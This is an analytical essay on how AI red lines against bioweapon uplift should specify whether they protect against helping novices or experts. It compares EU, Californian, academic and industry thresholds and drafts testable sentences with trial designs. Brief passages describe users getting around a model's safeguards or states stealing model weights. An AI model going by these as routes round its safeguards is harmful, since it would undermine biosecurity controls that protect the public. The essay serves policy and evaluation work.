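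Safeguards can also be missing where outsiders assume they are present. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report. The figure counts conversations with contractors, not dangerous requests, so it is not evidence that anyone received harmful help. But because such gaps can occur, a red-line text about deployment needs someone to check which users the safeguards cover.

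The Beijing sentence appears to be about effects on users. If it prohibits helping experts, then help to vetted users also counts towards a breach, because the sentence does not exempt them. These users include organisations given access to Mythos through Anthropic's verification programme for the life sciences. If only malicious users count, the evidence is much thinner. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that the company blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. A rule about novices would not cover them, because they were trained. It is also unclear from the block how much they had already learned, or whether they could have learned it elsewhere.

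Novices and experts also call for different defences. RAND (2026) suggests that cutting off access to key materials and information may stop a lone individual with little expertise. Well-funded groups and states are harder to stop, and it suggests that raising the costs of an attack or the chance of getting caught may work better against them. A rule about deployment therefore suits novices better, because filters on a public model are one way of cutting off information. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5's safeguards have limits against the most capable users. It thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining the model's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing its weights. A state that succeeded would not need the public version, so only a text about capability would cover that danger. The ministers' sentence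 measures capability most clearly, but it leaves out states.

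## Drafts that state the tier, and the case for leaving it open

The signatories did not specify whether the Beijing line prohibits helping novices or helping experts, and whether Mythos 5 crosses it depends on that choice. During 2025, European and Californian rule-makers, researchers in Berkeley, and an industry body that represents the largest AI companies came closer to specifying this in their own drafts.

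### A European code and a Californian statute

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) can help companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted it. Signatories must always examine four risks from their most capable models, including the risk of enabling CBRN attacks or accidents. The Code specifies that this includes significantly lowering "barriers to entry" for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the "potential impact" of an attack.

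The two phrases correspond roughly to help for novices and help for experts, as does NTI's contrast between easier access and a higher ceiling on harm. Under the glossary, the examples that follow "including" are the minimum a term requires. A company that examined only help to novices would therefore fall short of that minimum, although it could argue otherwise because the two phrases are joined by "or".

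The text leaves "malicious actors" undefined, though it describes another adversary in detail. Signatories must protect their models from hackers roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A similar description for biology, such as "one biology graduate with a year and €50,000", would settle the tier. Without one, each signatory writes its own scenarios, sets its own risk tiers and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Two companies could assess help to both novices and experts and still set very different limits.

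California's SB-53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk to include a model "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

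"Expert-level" describes the help, and the statute doesn't mention who receives it. A hurried reader could still mistake this for a rule about experts. If a student and a virologist get the same advice, and it is as good as a virologist's, both have received expert-level assistance. The student gains more because the virologist already knows most of it.

Companies have used the phrase with different users in mind. Amazon's threshold, which appears in Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, concerns "expert-level, interactive instruction" that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Magic's threshold, as METR quotes it in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, concerns "expert-level guidance" for both non-experts and experts. The legislators probably thought mainly of novices, though they did not put that word in the law. A California State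 Senate press release quotes the experts who advised the state describing weapons risks "for novices".

They were more precise about the baseline. A model's output does not count if people can find it in substantially similar form in a public source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot excuse its model's output on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives the same information, and the baseline does not rise as new models are released. The model must also contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. These conditions limit which harms count but do not specify how much a user must gain from the model.

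A tester could check for expert-level assistance by comparing a model's answers with those of specialists, without recruiting any novices. Some models already beat most specialists on virology questions, so a model could meet the Californian description even if no trial had shown that it helps students in a laboratory. However, the statute covers only general-purpose models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, so it excludes the specialised biological tools that may help experts most.

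### Numbers from Berkeley and a consensus from industry

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) is partly meant to help companies and governments keep the promises they made in Seoul. Its main threshold for CBRN weapons does not specify a user. A model crosses it if it is "substantially more useful" for malicious purposes than internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals.

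Unlike most drafters, they define "substantially" numerically. A model crosses the line if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it raises the attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points, or improves the accuracy or completeness of an attack plan by as much. If testers instead compare people with human experts, a model crosses the line when it gets a non-expert halfway to expert level, provided the gain is at least 10 points.

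In the invented example from the beginning, the novice's overall chance of success rises by 0.9 points and the expert's by 10, both below the 25-point line. But suppose the novice faces three stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance of success, and AI makes one of them certain. The gain at that stage is 90 points, so the model crosses the line even though 99 novices in 100 still fail. Whether testers measure one stage or the whole attack can therefore matter as much as whom they test.

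The halfway rule states a tier, because it can only apply to people who start below expert level. Raman and colleagues also warn that baselines "will differ widely for novice and expert actors". Web searches are a fair comparison for people with little training. They suggest adding specialist textbooks and technical documents that are not on the open internet for skilled people.

They set their thresholds earlier than a red line, to leave a margin of safety, and do not claim to draw red lines. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a similar idea. It applies a framework that the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, in which red lines are intolerable thresholds and yellow lines are early warnings. The framework also separates the source of a threat from the capability that enables it, which gives drafters an obvious place to specify the user's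 skill.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, states a tier most plainly. Its core threshold is whether a model significantly enables people "with limited scientific expertise" to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum reports full consensus only on measuring help to low-skilled people, but says help to people with doctorates may also need a threshold. It also concedes that developers must judge how much help is "significant".

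| Element | EU Code | SB-53 | Raman and colleagues, main threshold | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Malicious actors | None | None | People with limited scientific expertise |
| Activity | Every step from design to use | Creation or release | Information, planning and execution | Obtaining, producing or deploying |
| Agent | Any CBRN weapon or material | Any CBRN weapon | Any CBRN weapon | Any biological threat |
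| Size of increase | "Significantly", no baseline | Expert-level help that is not already public | 25 points in the worked-out version, against public and technical sources | "Significantly", against other resources |
| What must follow | No release unless the company finds the risk acceptable | The company follows its own published framework | Stronger risk management or a halt | More assessment or safeguards |
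| Tier | Both, with the size left to companies | Undefined | Undefined | Novice |

### The case for open wording

Leaving the tier open appeals to negotiators mainly because rivals can sign the result. Six large companies in the same business fully agreed only on novices. Governments with different laboratories and different enemies would find it even harder to agree on a clause about experts, because it could restrict their own scientists. The Global Call's organisers faced similar pressure and dropped the word "extinction" to keep signatories.

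Rivals who sign a sentence that leaves the tier open may not have agreed on much, however. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues summarise the Beijing line as forbidding help to "develop" weapons, although the signed text uses "design". They then match it to their own line, which forbids AI to conduct research on such weapons independently and so involves no human user. They are sympathetic readers, who consider the Beijing lines an initial step, though "somewhat ad hoc". If they can turn a ban on helping people into a ban on what AI does alone, governments with opposed interests will find more ways to differ. Those governments will also discover their differences when somebody's model is close to the line, which is a bad time to negotiate. The industry consensus suggests that competitors can sometimes agree on a tier in advance, at least for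 novices.

A second reason for open wording is that the science changes. The EU Code says readers should interpret it by its purpose so that it remains "future-proof". The Frontier Model Forum says that fixing a baseline to a year such as 2023 keeps the standard from shifting, but may become too rigid as the world changes. Anthropic had to revise its threshold for novel weapons after three months.

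Drafters can deal with this by putting the tier in the main text and the numbers in an annex that officials review regularly, because new science changes how much a model helps people but doesn't remove the difference between a student and a specialist. The Chemical Weapons Convention already combines a general ban with lists of chemicals. Under SB-53, California officials must consider every year whether to update the law's definitions of covered models and developers. This review excludes the weapons clause, but another legislature could include it.

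Two red lines, one for novices and one for experts, would close loopholes more reliably than an open noun such as "actors". A line about novices alone would miss the doctors in a group like Aum Shinrikyo, and a line about experts alone would miss a student with a good chatbot. An open noun seems to cover both, but it lets companies apply whichever test their peers already accept, and the only full consensus so far concerns novices. Help to experts could then fall outside the red line without anyone deciding to allow it. If a draft had two lines, a negotiator who wanted to drop the expert line would have to ask for its removal.

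Stating the tier in a red line would not help attackers, although some people worry that a precise line would show them what is dangerous. An attacker learns nothing useful from the phrase "people with a basic science background", and OpenAI and Anthropic have published such phrases for years. The sensitive parts of a threshold are the test tasks, the model's best answers and the steps where it helps most, which testers can keep confidential even if the line is public. Regulators take the worry seriously and let developers withhold some information from the public. California lets developers redact their published documents to protect public safety if they explain the redaction and keep the full version for five years. Signatories of the EU Code publish only summaries, from which they may remove sensitive details, while the European Commission's AI Office gets the whole framework.

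None of these reasons overcomes the problem that nobody can test a red line that doesn't state a tier. The World Economic Forum's *AI Red Lines*, to which Stuart Russell contributed, proposes that a good red line should forbid well-defined, measurable behaviour, address an obviously unacceptable harm, and apply consistently across places and times. It gives a ban on advising malicious people on weapons of mass destruction as an example, but acknowledges that this is hard to define clearly because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's "intent and background knowledge".

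This difficulty is a reason to name the user. A text that specifies a person with a basic science degree fixes the background knowledge, and testers can recruit such people. Intent remains a problem, but testers can handle it by giving participants a harmless version of an attacker's goal. If the text specifies nobody, each developer chooses its own participants. Existing CBRN evaluations already differ in their definitions of non-experts, baselines, scoring and decision rules, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that this makes the results hard to compare. If a red line doesn't name the user, two laboratories could honestly report opposite verdicts on the same model. Nobody could verify such a line, although the Global Call's signatories asked for red lines that are "clear and verifiable".

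Precision has drawbacks under the World Economic Forum's other two properties. Almost everyone would find it unacceptable for an AI system to coach a beginner through making a pandemic pathogen. But helping a specialist team alter a virus may be vaccine research, so a line for experts needs either an exception for legitimate work or a test that singles out weapons development. A line for novices is harder to apply consistently, because a science degree doesn't mean the same thing in every country. A text could avoid this by describing what people can do in a laboratory instead of what they have studied.

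Open wording is therefore reasonable in a first declaration of principle, where the aim is to get as many signatures as possible. It is much harder to defend in a rule meant to stop a company from releasing a model.

### A sentence for each tier

Most of the wording for two testable red lines already exists. The one for novices could read: "No developer may deploy an AI system that raises by 10 percentage points or more the share of people with a basic STEM background who can produce a known biological threat, compared with the same people using the tools available in 2021." The basic STEM background comes from Anthropic's 2025 threshold, the known biological threat and the 2021 baseline from OpenAI's, and the ban on deployment from the Global Call's example.

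The 10 points come from *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI. It supposes that AI lets an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates synthesise pathogens as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan attacks. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reached similar median figures, but with high uncertainty. The estimate is still a better basis for a number than an adverb is, because critics can dispute each step of the calculation.

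A tester applying the sentence would have to count successes in the laboratory instead of grading written plans, because *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* identifies practical skill as one of the main barriers for novices. The tester could largely repeat the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, with graduates as participants. Since the sentence concerns deployment, the system would keep its safeguards, and participants could try to get around them. The comparison group would need a search engine without AI summaries to match the 2021 baseline.

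By a rough calculation, the results of the earlier trial rule out a gain of more than about seven percentage points on its core tasks. So under this sentence, unlike the Beijing one, we could have concluded that those models did not cross the line, at least on those tasks. If a newer model raised success from the internet group's 6.6% to 16.6%, a new trial would need about 160 people in each group, twice as many as the earlier trial had, for a four in five chance of detecting the gain. It would also take longer than the 20 business days that the EU Code suggests as a minimum for most evaluations.

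A line for experts could read: "A developer must halt development of any AI model that, without its safeguards, raises an expert team's chance of developing a highly dangerous novel biological threat by 25 percentage points or more, compared with the same team using specialist textbooks and technical documents." The type of threat and the requirement to halt come from OpenAI's Critical level, and the 25-point threshold and the baseline come from Raman and colleagues. The line applies to the model without its safeguards because the most capable users may get around them or steal the model.

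No tester could let a team finish such a project, so the tester would have to estimate the chance of success from substitute tasks. One group of specialist teams would work on a harmless design problem with the model and another without it. Both groups would need the same design software, or the trial might measure the software's effect instead of the model's. If the trial recorded only whether each team succeeded, and the model raised the success rate from 20% to 45%, the tester would need about 50 teams in each group. If independent specialists instead graded each design out of 100, and scores typically varied by about 20 points between teams, about ten teams in each group might be enough.

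Even that would be a large step up from current practice. MCNAIR estimates that the exercises behind Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.1 may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons, and criticises the company for not asking outsiders to check the result. Twenty teams of three would need 60 specialists, preferably with no ties to the developer, in a field with few top experts. The tester would also have to build some of the designs in harmless organisms to find out whether the ones graders preferred work better.
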